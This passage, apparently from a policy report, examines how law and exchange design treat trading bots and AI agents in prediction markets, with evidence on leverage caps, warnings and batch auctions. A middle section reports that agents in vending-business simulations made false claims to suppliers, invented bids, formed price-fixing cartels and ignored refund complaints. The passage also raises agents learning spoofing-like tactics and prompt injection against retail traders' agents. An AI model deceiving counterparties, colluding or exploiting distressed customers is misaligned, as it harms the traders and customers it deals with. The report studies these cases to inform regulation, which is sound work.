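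The duty binds firms that the FCA authorises, and a firm that trades only its own money may not need authorisation. It covers a firm with no direct relationship to the customer only if the firm can materially influence the customer's outcome. A company that designs a risky product for others to sell would be covered. A trading firm that posts anonymous offers on an exchange probably would not be, because it neither designs the product nor communicates with the people who buy it.

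The duty also doesn't require firms to prevent every loss, since a customer who understands a risk may still choose to take it. Customers cannot sue for a breach of the duty itself, so they depend on the regulator and the ombudsman.

The duty doesn't cover ordinary sports betting because the Gambling Commission regulates it. The Commission has a more specific rule that requires betting companies to stop marketing to customers who show strong signs of harm and to stop offering them new bonuses. An American VIP host who sent a bonus to someone talking about quitting would risk breaking that rule in Britain.

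### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to whoever supplies or uses an AI system, so it covers a trading firm that operates in the EU even if the firm has no customer relationship with the people it trades against. Article 5 has prohibited certain uses of AI since February 2025. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Two of these prohibitions could apply to trading agents.

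The first covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An agent that invented news reports to sell contracts could meet all these conditions. Posting a high price in an order book is not such a technique, and the buyers already wanted the contract before the agent made an offer.

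The second prohibits AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", and again requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. The list leaves out most of what makes people lose money in these markets, such as overrating small chances or chasing losses, which a middle-class professional with no disability may also do. A severe gambling disorder might count as a disability, but a court would have to decide that.

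Either prohibition can apply to a system that distorts behaviour, even if nobody intended it to. If a betting company's agent learned by trial and error that its messages worked best on people in severe poverty, the company could not defend itself just by saying that it had never asked for this. According to the Act's preamble, harm can build up over time, so a series of small nightly losses might qualify. A one-cent loss for each of ten million people is harder to bring under the prohibitions, because no individual suffers much.

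The Act covers only AI systems, which it defines by their ability to infer how to produce outputs. A bot that follows a few rules written by a person is not covered, even if it makes the same trades as an AI agent.

### Trades that fall between the rules

Applied to the kinds of conduct discussed in the previous sections, the three bodies of law give quite different results.

| What the agent does | US derivatives law | UK Consumer Duty | EU AI Act, Article 5 |
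|---|---|---|---|
| Sells overpriced longshots to anyone | Lawful | Probably doesn't apply | Probably lawful |
| Quotes a worse price to a known habitual loser | Probably lawful | Depends on the firm's role | Lawful unless a listed vulnerability is involved |
| Urges someone chasing losses to bet more | No general ban | Probably a breach by an authorised firm | Arguable |
| Spreads a false story and trades on it | Illegal | A breach by an authorised firm | Probably illegal if the harm is significant |

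The first row is a gap in the law only if open offers should be unlawful, and the case for that is weak. The second row is more troubling. Kalshi's parlay system may let a maker recognise a customer and adjust the quote. American exchanges must give traders impartial access and charge comparable fees for comparable access, but those duties fall on the exchange and don't require an independent maker to quote every customer the same price. The maker is also not the customer's broker, and it doesn't deceive the customer by honestly quoting a bad price.

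Responsibility is also split between two companies. The exchange can see that a customer has deposited money five times in one night, but a separate market maker, which may not know about the deposits, sets the price of the customer's next parlay. Each company can follow its own rules while the customer keeps losing, and neither has a general duty under federal law to step in.

American law also leaves open how closely an operator must watch an agent that learns. Suppose an agent discovers that placing large orders and cancelling them attracts buyers at better prices. This looks like spoofing, but the spoofing law requires an intention to cancel, and the operator may never have told the agent to do it. An operator who ignored the pattern once it was obvious could still be considered reckless under Rule 180.1. In 2015, the CFTC proposed making firms test and monitor their trading algorithms,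 which would have made it harder for them to claim they hadn't noticed. It withdrew the plan in 2020 and instead adopted principles that apply to exchanges.

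## Could an AI agent be built or required not to exploit people?

A trading agent needs a rule it can apply to a particular order or message, so telling it not to exploit people isn't enough. Three rules seem worth testing. The agent could refuse to trade against retail traders, make no use of signs that a customer is in distress or chasing losses, or avoid messages and orders meant to cause an error. All three are narrower than a ban on profiting from wrong prices, which is the rule many people would think of first.

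### Why not ban profiting from wrong prices?

Suppose a contract on a team winning its league sells at 8 cents, and an agent calculates that the team has a 6% chance. The buyers may be overrating a small chance, or they may not have heard that the team's best player was injured an hour ago. Or a buyer may be a bar owner who has promised free drinks if the team wins and wants to insure against it. In each case the agent places the same order to sell at 8 cents and expects the same profit of 2 cents. It usually can't tell which explanation is right.

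A trader who is neither hedging nor trading for fun has no reason to trade at a price it considers exactly right, so the ban would stop nearly all trading for profit. It would apply even to a market maker who thinks a coin flip is worth 50 cents and offers it at 51. And if nobody who believed the 6% estimate could sell at 8 cents, little would push the price down. A workable rule has to depend on something else, such as who the other trader is or what the agent did to get them to trade.

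### Refusing to trade with retail traders

An agent in an anonymous order book doesn't know who accepts its offers. To enforce a ban on trades between professional and retail accounts, the exchange would have to label each account and block matches between the two groups. This is feasible, since American options exchanges already treat a customer who averages more than 390 orders a day over a month as a professional. A regulator could check the exchange's matching records, though a firm might get around the ban by trading through a middleman allowed to deal with both groups.

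In Silverman and colleagues' data, the Polymarket bots' entire net profit came from other wallets. If those wallets are mostly retail, a rule against profiting from retail traders would remove nearly all of the bots' profit as a group, and with it their reason to quote prices.

Retail traders would then have to trade with one another. If bots quote a fair coin flip at 49 and 51 cents and the best human quotes are 45 and 55, a person who buys would overpay by five cents instead of one. Less skilled traders would still lose money, but to more skilled amateurs.

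A narrower version would let agents post offers to retail traders but not accept theirs. This would protect an amateur who leaves an offer open while the news changes. But the amateur's offers would take longer to fill, since only other people could accept them.

### Making no use of distress

An anonymous market maker could follow this rule at no cost, because it never sees a customer's deposits or losing streaks. The rule matters for betting companies and for market makers that quote prices to individual customers.

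An operator could try to comply by deleting deposit histories from the agent's data. The agent might still infer much of this information from the time of night, the size of the stake and the minutes since the last bet. Deleting the data would also prevent the operator from noticing customers who need help. A better approach would let the agent use signs of distress to reduce or stop its offers, but never to increase them.

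A regulator could test this with invented customers. It might create 1,000 pairs of accounts that are identical except that one account in each pair has just received five deposits in one night. If the agent sends a bonus to 300 of the accounts that show this sign of distress and 100 of the others, it is breaking the rule, and the regulator can see that without understanding its code. Researchers have long used matched pairs to detect discrimination by employers and landlords. A company might learn to recognise the test accounts, so the regulator would also want records of the offers real customers received.

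In the earlier bonus example, the sportsbook made money by sending a $20 offer to people chasing losses and lost money by sending it to casual bettors. If the agent had to treat both groups alike, the offer would be profitable only where more than one customer in six was chasing losses. In most places the company would presumably stop sending it. The company would lose the profit it made from people chasing losses, but this wouldn't reduce liquidity in an order book, because no quotes there depend on the bonus.

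### Not causing errors

The rule against deceiving other traders is the easiest of the three for an agent to follow, because it requires no information about them. Everything relevant is in the agent's own messages, orders and records.

A cancelled order is weak evidence of deception, because honest market makers cancel orders whenever the news changes. A repeated pattern is more suspicious. Suppose an agent wants to sell 100 contracts at 52 cents. It posts an order to buy 5,000 at 49 cents, sells its 100 to people attracted by the apparent demand, and cancels the large order seconds later. If it did this 200 times, an innocent explanation would be hard to believe. An investigator can check the agent's messages by comparing its claims with its records of what it knew.

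The rule would cost an honest trader almost nothing, and American law on fraud and manipulation already covers most of it. The rule might also improve liquidity, because market makers who worry less about false news can quote narrower spreads.

### What agents do when told only to make money

Experiments suggest that operators can't count on agents to follow such rules unprompted. The best-known test is Vending-Bench, created by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents. A language model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, buying stock from suppliers and setting prices. In the Arena version, several models, usually four, run competing businesses at the same location. Each starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and can email its rivals and trade with them. Andon Labs instructs each model to run its business profitably, and neither encourages nor forbids deception.

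Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, analysed 2,583 emails between agents from 20 Arena runs with 13 different models. They classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices. False claims were the most common, and every run contained some misaligned emails. The odds that an agent's reply would be misaligned were 1.65 times as high after it received a misaligned email, enough to raise a 12% chance to about 18%. Being short of stock had a similar effect. The researchers found no evidence that stronger models took particular advantage of weaker ones.

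This method would be useful to regulators. One language model classified each email, ordinary code checked its factual claims against the simulator's log, and another model looked for intent in the sender's recorded reasoning. An investigator could do much the same with a trading firm's messages and orders, if the firm were required to keep them.

Models from the same developer behaved quite differently. According to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut after telling a supplier that it bought 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it had also ordered from competitors. A later model, Opus 4.8, still joined price cartels, but less often. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the later model showed none of the earlier deception and made lower profits.

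The deception returned within two weeks, when a newer model, Fable 5, falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Claude Opus 5 then set a record average final balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that warranted refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

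The evidence is mixed on whether honesty lowers an agent's earnings. Opus 4.8 may have earned less because others took advantage of it, as Anthropic's own documentation mentions the model's weak resistance to adversarial agents. GPT-5.5 beat the less scrupulous Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has an interest in that comparison. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reported the post.

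The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes Harvard Business School research that found a "broad pattern" of misconduct in a vending simulation. This appears to be a study that Li and colleagues cite as using the same Arena records, in which case it isn't independent confirmation. By contrast, older agents that Andon Labs put in charge of real vending machines in 2025 regularly prioritized pleasing customers over profit. None made a meaningful profit, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

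A shop is only a rough model of an order book. A trading agent on an exchange mostly sends prices and quantities, so it has no supplier to mislead by email, although an agent that also controlled a social media account would have many opportunities to make false claims. The cartels are more relevant. If four makers who would normally compete to quote 49 and 51 cents all quoted 47 and 53, takers would overpay by three cents instead of one.

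### Agents that bargain for people

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell personal belongings for 69 of its staff. Each person had $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without asking anyone for approval. In the version whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

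Anthropic ran three other versions. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus agents received $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus agents paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

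People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice, and they rated their deals as fair as the others rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance alone would often produce.

The participants were volunteers and colleagues, and Anthropic did not make the market especially adversarial. A sale of belongings also differs from a bet because both sides can gain. Someone who gets only $38 for an unwanted bicycle still benefits from getting rid of it, whereas one side's gain on an event contract is the other's loss. An order book shows everyone the same price, so a strong agent can't negotiate a better price from a weak one. The experiment is closer to Kalshi's parlay market, where market makers quote a price to each customer who asks.

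### What developers' own rules say

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that when Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. It also says Claude should not influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. In trading, these principles would seem to permit openly offering the 6% contract at 8 cents, but not spreading a false rumour or timing a bonus for a customer's worst moment. Published principles don't guarantee good conduct, however. Fable 5 came out five months after the constitution and still misled a supplier.

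Anthropic's usage policy applies to its customers rather than the model. The 2025 version prohibits fraud and predatory practices. It classifies consumer-facing financial advice as high-risk, which means a qualified professional must review it and the consumer must be told that AI is involved. Neither document defines a fair price for a contract.

OpenAI's equivalent of the constitution is its Model Spec, which previously instructed models to obey users and developers except when a request fell into specific harmful categories (OpenAI, 2025). The revision of 29 October 2026, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, puts more weight on judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. Two of the five values it is organised around are minimising harm, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care for the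 circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

These values fit the rules on distress and deception well. They are harder to apply to ordinary trades, because someone else's loss is a foreseeable consequence of every winning bet. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and noticed that users can now override the principle on controlling side effects. A trader could perhaps tell the model not to worry about other traders. Under the new text, the model also should not get around a prohibition by delegating the task, so it shouldn't ask another agent to spread a rumour for it.

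OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. The company's usage policies were more direct about gambling, at least in 2024, when they barred developers from facilitating it for real money. Whether that covers Kalshi depends on whether its contracts count as gambling, which American states and the CFTC are fighting over.

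### Would restraint just leave the profit to someone else?

If one of ten bots selling overpriced longshots stops, the other nine will sell to the same buyers at the same or a worse price. For open offers, this is a nearly decisive objection to voluntary restraint.

The argument that other agents would exploit people anyway is much weaker for targeted offers. If a betting company decides not to message a customer at 3 a.m., a rival can't easily send the message instead, because the rival lacks that customer's records and may not have their phone number. Some customers have accounts with several companies, so rivals could still replace some of these messages. An agent that doesn't spread a false rumour also leaves one fewer rumour in circulation, whatever other agents do.

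A law can reduce the problem by binding every operator at once, while a developer's policy binds only people who use its models. Those people can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Many profitable bots follow fixed rules without a language model, so a model developer's policy doesn't affect them.

### Bot labels and responsibility

Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity to sell them something. The rule makes sense for chat messages, where a person may trust a friendly stranger more than a program. Labeling bots' quotes on an order book would help less. If programs post nearly all the quotes, customers would see "bot" beside almost every price and learn nothing about whether the price was good.

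Public labels could even help predatory traders find people to exploit, because if every bot were labeled, any order without a label would come from a person. Confidential labels avoid this, and European rules already require firms to flag algorithmic orders to the trading venue. For prediction markets, such flags could accompany the trader-identity data that American exchanges will soon have to collect. Researchers would then no longer have to guess from trade counts which accounts are automated.

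Most of the responsibility for an agent's conduct belongs to its deployer, the firm or person who uses it. The deployer chooses the goal, supplies the data and keeps the profit. After the Arena results, a trading firm that gave an agent a profit target and no rules of conduct could hardly claim that deception was unforeseeable. But a private person who rents a ready-made trading agent can't inspect it, so the company selling it should be responsible for how it behaves.

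*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) goes further and argues that agents should be certified before they make market decisions. A certificate would have to cover a specific version of the model, because Opus 4.8 might have passed a test for deception that Fable 5, released less than two weeks later, would have failed.

### An agent for the retail trader

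The opposite remedy is to give ordinary people their own agents, which could fix several expensive habits. One is buying late, which explained most of casual traders' disadvantage against bots in Della Vedova's Polymarket data. A personal agent could watch for early opportunities while its owner was at work.

It could also get better prices by posting offers and waiting for someone to accept them, though some would never fill, and others would fill just after bad news. Before its owner bought a parlay, it could tell them how much such a bet loses on average. It could recommend a broker whose customers get better prices on options.

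It is harder for an agent to help its owner with self-control, because the owner can switch it off. Users of OpenAI's consumer agents, called dots, can decide in advance what an agent may do, and a separate check runs before it acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). A betting agent with similar controls could refuse deposits above $100 a month and make its owner wait a day before raising the limit. That would help only if the owner couldn't deposit directly through the betting app in the meantime.

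An agent can't make money for everyone who bets. Suppose 1,000 people each bet $100 a month and lose an average of $5, with $3 going to professionals and $2 to the exchange in fees. If they all had agents that forecast as well as the professionals, they might save the $3, but they would still lose an average of $2 each, or $2,000 a month in total, unless they bet less. Buying early would also help less, because the early price would rise once everyone's agent was buying at it. And not everyone can save money by posting offers and waiting, because someone has to accept them.

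Popular agents would also create a new way to exploit the people who use them. If 100,000 people used the same agent, a professional could run a copy, predict what it was about to buy and buy first. Someone else could plant a false news report where the agents would find it. Anthropic raises a related worry about prompt injection, in which hidden instructions cause an agent to do something its owner doesn't want. A rule against causing people to make errors should therefore also cover causing errors in their agents.

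Competition between agent providers may not solve these problems. In Project Deal, people didn't notice that they had the weaker agent, and in trading, luck would make the difference even harder to see. A good agent would usually advise against trading if its user wants to make money and has no special knowledge, but a company that earns a fee on every trade has little reason to sell such an agent.

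## Which limits on products, venues and firms have worked?

Limits on what people can buy, or how much they can stake, have a better record than warnings and voluntary limits. The most striking result came from a narrower change, when Polymarket altered how it settles its short Bitcoin contracts and the profits of suspected manipulators almost disappeared. But each measure reduces only some kinds of loss. A short delay on orders, for example, may protect people from faster traders but doesn't help someone who overpays for a longshot.

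### Bans on binary options

On 2 July 2018, Europe's markets regulator, ESMA, stopped firms from selling binary options, which pay a fixed sum or nothing, to retail customers. The ban was temporary, but according to ESMA (2020), nearly all national regulators in the EU then adopted their own permanent rules. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, made its ban permanent in April 2019.

The FCA forecast that its ban would save customers up to £17 million a year. The ban targets losses caused by the product's high price and by people overrating their chances. Licensed sellers lose business as a result. The ban's main weakness is that many sellers were unlicensed firms abroad that could ignore it, so a determined customer might end up with a worse firm than before.

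American regulators are moving the other way. Dai and colleagues note that the SEC approved binary options on share indices at Nasdaq in April 2026 and an extension of Cboe's in July. Europe's experience is an imperfect guide to these products, or to Kalshi, because European sellers usually set the price themselves and took the other side of the trade, whereas market makers on an exchange compete to offer the best price. The European bans therefore removed the sellers' conflict of interest as well as the product.

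### Caps on borrowed money

A contract for difference (CFD) pays the change in the price of an asset, such as a currency, to someone who doesn't own it. The customer puts down only part of the asset's value. At leverage of 200 to 1, a £100 deposit controls £20,000 of currency, and a fall of 0.5% wipes out the deposit. A spread of 0.01% costs £2, or 2% of the deposit. With leverage capped at 30 to 1, the same deposit controls £3,000, a fall of 3.3% wipes it out, and the spread costs 30 pence.

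ESMA capped leverage on CFDs from August 2018, and the FCA later adopted permanent rules. FinanceFeeds' *FCA makes changes to Handbook regarding CFD offering restrictions* lists the FCA's proposals, which cap leverage at between 30 to 1 and 2 to 1, depending on the asset, and limit customers' losses to the money in their account. The proposals also require firms to close losing positions early, stop offering inducements to trade and publish the share of customers who lose money.

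The best evidence on leverage caps comes from the United States, which limited leverage for retail currency traders in 2010. *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?* (Heimer and Simsek, 2019) compared these traders with similar ones outside the country. The cap reduced trading volume by 23% and high-leverage traders' losses by 40%, without changing the spreads brokers charged. People presumably still misjudged the market, but with less money at stake.

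In Britain, the FCA had estimated that retail clients lost £1.07 billion a year on CFDs. According to Lewis Silkin, it values its protections at £267 million to £451 million a year, which would be 25% to 42% of those losses. To estimate the effect of lower leverage, the FCA compared clients of firms that had reduced their leverage limits in 2014–15 with clients of firms that had not.

The FCA expected the cap to cost firms much less than it saves their clients. *FCA Expects up to £55m Drop in 2019-21 Profit* (Skinner, 2020) reports a forecast fall in firms' profit of £38.5 million to £55.3 million over 2019-21, compared with savings to clients of at least £267 million in a single year. Part of what clients lose goes to the banks and trading firms with which CFD firms offset their risk, which could explain some of the gap. The profit forecast also relied on information from only two firms.

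Australia's regulator reported that retail CFD losses fell by about 90% in the six months after its own cap began in March 2021, but it was comparing them with an unusually volatile pandemic year. Losses didn't stay that low. Patankar and Rath cite Australian figures showing that 68% of retail CFD investors lost money in the 2024 financial year and that total losses exceeded A$458 million.

The share of customers who lose money is a poor test of a leverage cap. LeapRate's *ESMA admits* reported that more retail traders lost money after the European cap. *Polish Retail Traders Profitability Spikes Higher in Q1* (Majewski, 2019) reported the opposite for Poland a few months later. Market movements can change the share from one quarter to the next. A cap can also help customers without changing the share, for example by reducing a loss from £1,000 to £300.

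Critics object that customers just move to offshore brokers. Those who do drop out of the regulator's figures, so the recorded saving may be too large. Euromoney's *Europe’s retail FX CFD ban ‘ineffective’ before being scrapped* found little evidence that ESMA had done anything except push business offshore, but that conclusion goes too far given the American results. Customers can also escape the cap without leaving. Lewis Silkin describes the FCA's concern that firms press people to claim they are professionals, who don't get the same protection. Customers can also buy leveraged products outside the CFD rules, such as turbo certificates. In Germany, 74% of retail investors in these certificates lost money between 2019 and 2023, a total of €3.4 billion.

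### India's curbs on weekly options

India's market regulator, SEBI, tried to curb trading in options that are about to expire. From 20 November 2024, it allowed each exchange to offer weekly options on only one index, raised the minimum contract size to between ₹1.5 million and ₹2 million, and made option sellers put up more money on expiry days. The government had raised the tax on derivatives trades seven weeks earlier.

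Patankar and Rath compared the quarter before these changes with the first quarter of 2025. The number of people trading index options fell by 26.8%, while the number trading options on individual shares, which the weekly limit didn't affect, fell by 9.4%. Both groups faced the higher tax, so the difference suggests that SEBI's rules drove some people out of index options. But the total number of traders had already begun to fall, and Patankar and Rath stress that their data don't prove cause and effect.

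Trading soon recovered. Average daily spending on index options fell from ₹659 billion before the rules to ₹548 billion in the following months, then reached ₹1.18 trillion by March 2026. Weekly contracts' share of this trading dropped from 98% to 82%, then returned to 97% as people moved to the weekly contracts that remained. Some trading also moved between exchanges, falling by more than a quarter on the National Stock Exchange in the first few months but rising on its smaller rival, BSE. The clearest sign of the change SEBI wanted was that the share of trading on expiry day fell from 70% to 59%.

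The effect on losses is harder to judge. Individuals' losses rose by 41% in the year to March 2025, according to The Week's *91pc of individual traders lose money in equity derivatives in FY25* (2025), but the rules applied for only about the last four months of that year. Losses fell by 18% the next year, but only because fewer people traded.

SEBI's action against Jane Street, which it temporarily barred in July 2025, may explain some of that fall. Before costs, individuals lost ₹226 billion less on options than in the previous year. Foreign funds, which Jane Street partly traded through, made ₹237 billion less, while the profits of firms trading with their own money hardly changed. The figures don't show which foreign funds made less, but they are a reason to doubt that the weekly limits caused the whole fall.

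Brokers and exchanges lose fees when people stop trading, and small investors lose access to small contracts that some used as insurance. The larger minimum size also requires people who stay to make bigger bets, even as it keeps out those with little money. Average turnover per index options trader rose by 12% after the change, although this may just be because the smallest traders left.

### Do warnings change anything?

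A compulsory warning that most customers lose money is meant to correct customers' overoptimism. It is the easiest measure to defend because it costs firms little and leaves everyone free to trade, but it is probably also the easiest to ignore.

Since July 2023, Indian brokers have had to tell customers at login that nine out of ten individual derivatives traders lose money. The warning didn't stop the number of traders from rising by 43% in the year to March 2024 and by 11% the year after, though growth might have been even faster without it.

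People can believe a warning that most customers lose money and still expect to be the exception. An overconfident person who reads that 70% of customers lose will assume they are in the other 30%. The figure depends on the period it covers. American currency dealers must publish the share of profitable accounts each quarter, and about two-thirds of accounts lose money in a typical quarter. The share that lose money over a full year would usually be higher.

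Trials of gambling messages suggest that wording matters. In experiments by Newall and colleagues, people understood a message better and thought they were less likely to win when it gave the share of stakes that a game keeps (such as 10%) rather than the share it returns (90%). But better understanding doesn't always change behaviour. Newall and colleagues found no convincing evidence that a British slogan urging gamblers to take time to think reduced betting, and the American bettors who saw their own past results remained just as optimistic.

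A warning would be more useful if it appeared beside a particular bet and gave the cost in dollars, such as "This parlay costs $1.70 on average for every $10 you bet." Customers would find it harder to assume they are the exception, though people who think they can pick winners may dismiss this warning too.

### Limits on customers

Deposit limits, stake limits and self-exclusion target a lack of self-control. They work much better when customers can't easily avoid them.

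In September 2026, Polymarket introduced optional deposit limits and resources on addiction. Critics said that voluntary tools weren't enough (Cohen, 2026, *Polymarket is facing calls for more regulation. It’s introducing sportsbook-style safeguards*). Trials support the critics. Ivanova and colleagues (2019) prompted customers of a Nordic gambling site to set a deposit limit. Prompted customers were more likely to set one, but they lost about as much as customers who saw no prompt. In an Australian trial by Heirene and Gainsbury, fewer than 1% of the betting customers who received a message about limits set one. Customers can also choose a limit too high to matter, or open an account with another company.

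Norway has gone much further. It removed slot machines from shops and cafés in 2007. Lund surveyed people before and after the ban and found that they gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems afterwards, with little sign that they had switched to other games. Since 2016, the state gambling company has limited each customer's losses to 20,000 kroner (about $2,000) a month across all its games. In national surveys, the share of people with a gambling problem fell from 1.4% in 2019 to 0.6% in 2022, but the limit was already in force in 2019, so something else must have contributed. Norway also tightened its rules on advertising by foreign gambling companies in this period. The monthly limit doesn't apply on foreign sites, and it is too high to protect someone with a low income.

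Britain cut the maximum stake on roulette machines in betting shops from £100 to £2 in April 2019. A player can spin every 20 seconds, and the machine keeps an average of about 2.7% of each stake. Someone betting the maximum would have lost an average of £486 an hour before the change and less than £10 after it. But the same machines offer slot games with a £2 limit and a spin every 2.5 seconds. If such a game keeps 8%, someone betting the maximum would lose an average of £230 an hour. A stake limit does little for a person who can bet again almost immediately, and the same would be true of a stake limit on micro-bets.

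The lower stake hurt betting shops, and a few months later William Hill said it would close about 700 of them. Britain has since limited stakes on online slots to £5, or £2 for adults under 25.

British betting companies must also check public records for signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy, when a customer's net deposits exceed £150 in 30 days. This light check will miss someone who is gambling their rent money but hasn't yet fallen behind. Checking income and debts as well could catch more people, but many customers who can afford their losses would resent showing a betting company their finances, and some would move to unlicensed sites that don't require this.

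Self-exclusion restricts only people who ask for it, so it is hard to object to. Britain and Australia both have national registers that cover all licensed online betting companies. In a 2021 evaluation of the British register, GAMSTOP, about four in five users said they had stopped gambling or cut down. That figure overstates the register's effect, because people who join are already trying to quit and some would have succeeded without it. The register also does nothing for people who never sign up.

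### Charging takers

Exchanges can discourage fast trading by charging for it. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* reported that in January 2026, Polymarket introduced taker fees on its 15-minute crypto contracts to deter bots from trading on out-of-date prices. According to Polymarket (2026), the fee was highest on a 50-cent contract, at 1.56% of the price, or 0.78 cents. A bot that expects to gain half a cent would no longer trade, but one that pays 52 cents for a contract that has just become worth 70 would still keep more than 17 cents of its 18-cent gain.

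Armani (2026), in *Faster, Shorter, More Automated*, found that bots still accounted for 62% of takers' volume in 15-minute contracts and 55% in five-minute ones between mid-February and mid-March, with fees in force. The paper gives no figure from before the fees, so the fees may still have reduced the bots' share. In contracts lasting four hours or more, the bots' share was 31%. Longer contracts may therefore do more than fees to give slower people a chance.

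All takers pay the fee, including those who never tried to trade faster than others. Polymarket collected $23.7 million in the first 83 days and passed on 20% to 25% of it to makers, which may have narrowed spreads somewhat. It extended fees to markets on most other subjects at the end of March.

Polymarket also refunds some of the fees its most active takers pay, and these are the accounts most likely to be bots. Since 20 November, the top tier has received a 60% rebate, according to Polymarket's change log. In categories with higher fees, a casual user now pays a 1.25-cent fee to buy a 50-cent contract, while a top-tier trader pays half a cent after the rebate.

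The programme also gives people a reason to buy longshots. A trader's tier depends on how much they trade, and Polymarket's rules give cheap contracts extra weight. A $50 purchase at 5 cents counts for 1.9 times as much as one at 50 cents. The November changes kept this weighting.

Kalshi also began charging makers a fee on parlays in August 2026, on the same day that Polymarket opened parlays to everyone (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers*). The fee is unlikely to help bettors, because makers can recover it by quoting worse odds.

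### Slowing down fast orders

On some contracts, Polymarket holds a taker's order for a fraction of a second before matching it. This gives makers time to withdraw old offers when news arrives, so they can quote narrower spreads.

The taker can't cancel during the delay, according to Polymarket's documentation, but the maker can. Ordinary customers may also lose the price they accepted.

Polymarket cut the delay on crypto contracts from 250 milliseconds to 50 on 17 August 2026, then raised it to 150 on 4 September. Researchers could compare spreads and bots' profits before and after each change. But the cut came only days after Polymarket changed how it settles five-minute contracts, so longer contracts would be better to study.

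On Crypto.com's prediction market, customers wait three seconds when they bet on sport, but market makers don't. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025) points out that this may let professionals change their prices first. The exemption could help customers if it leads to narrower spreads, but a fan who has just seen a goal loses their only chance to bet while they know more than the professionals. Kalshi has also asked for permission to delay some orders, according to a news page on the crypto exchange MEXC.

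### How a batch auction works

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a more thorough solution in 2015. In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a second, and then fills them all at a single price. Here is how this removes the reward for being first:

1. News arrives, and a contract that a maker is offering at 52 cents is suddenly worth 70.
2. In an ordinary order book, the exchange handles orders one at a time. The maker tries to cancel, but ten bots are trying to buy, and one of them will probably get there first. It gains 18 cents at the maker's expense.
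3. In a batch auction, the exchange treats all orders that arrive within the same second as simultaneous. The maker usually has time to cancel.
4. If the maker doesn't cancel, all ten bots want the same contracts. Arriving first doesn't help, so they have to outbid one another.
5. Their bids push the auction price close to 70 cents. The maker receives that price, and there is almost nothing left for the winning bot to gain.

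Speed still matters if news arrives just before the auction closes, but a bot one millisecond faster than the maker has a useful advantage for only about a thousandth of each second.

Without such a rule, each firm must pay for faster equipment to keep up with the others, and investors bear the cost through wider spreads, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured these speed races on the London Stock Exchange and estimated that eliminating them would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%.

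A batch auction can't help someone who pays 8 cents for a 6% chance of a dollar. If a thousand people bid 8 cents during the same second and sellers ask 8 cents, the auction price is 8 cents. The buyers overpay because they overvalue the contract, regardless of whose order arrived first.

In the late 1990s, Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches, once or twice every 90 seconds. Barber, Lee, Liu and Odean found that trading still reduced individual investors' returns there by 3.8 percentage points a year.

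Batch auctions would take away the money that fast trading firms make from speed and that exchanges make by selling them faster connections. According to the account of Budish and colleagues' work in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, this is why established exchanges haven't adopted batch auctions. Other traders would wait up to a second for each trade. This hardly matters for an election contract, but some might prefer a rival exchange that fills their orders at once.

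### Settling on an average price

Polymarket's switch to an average settlement price for its five-minute Bitcoin contracts has the strongest results of any measure an exchange has taken. Dai and colleagues identified 921 wallets as likely manipulators in the 79 days before the switch. Over that period, those wallets made $7.4 million in the windows that showed signs of manipulation. Over the next 79 days, the same wallets made $8,000.

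Some of this fall was bound to happen, because the researchers chose the wallets partly for their profits, and traders who profit from luck rarely keep doing so. But luck can't explain why the unusual late trading on Binance largely disappeared at the same time. The researchers also found no sign that manipulators were spreading their trades over the new averaging period. Longer contracts seem to help too. The late surge in trading was about 7% for 15-minute contracts and 50% for five-minute ones.

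The change costs honest traders almost nothing, but it makes the contract a little harder to understand and does not protect people who bet on Bitcoin too often.

### Taxes on bets and trades

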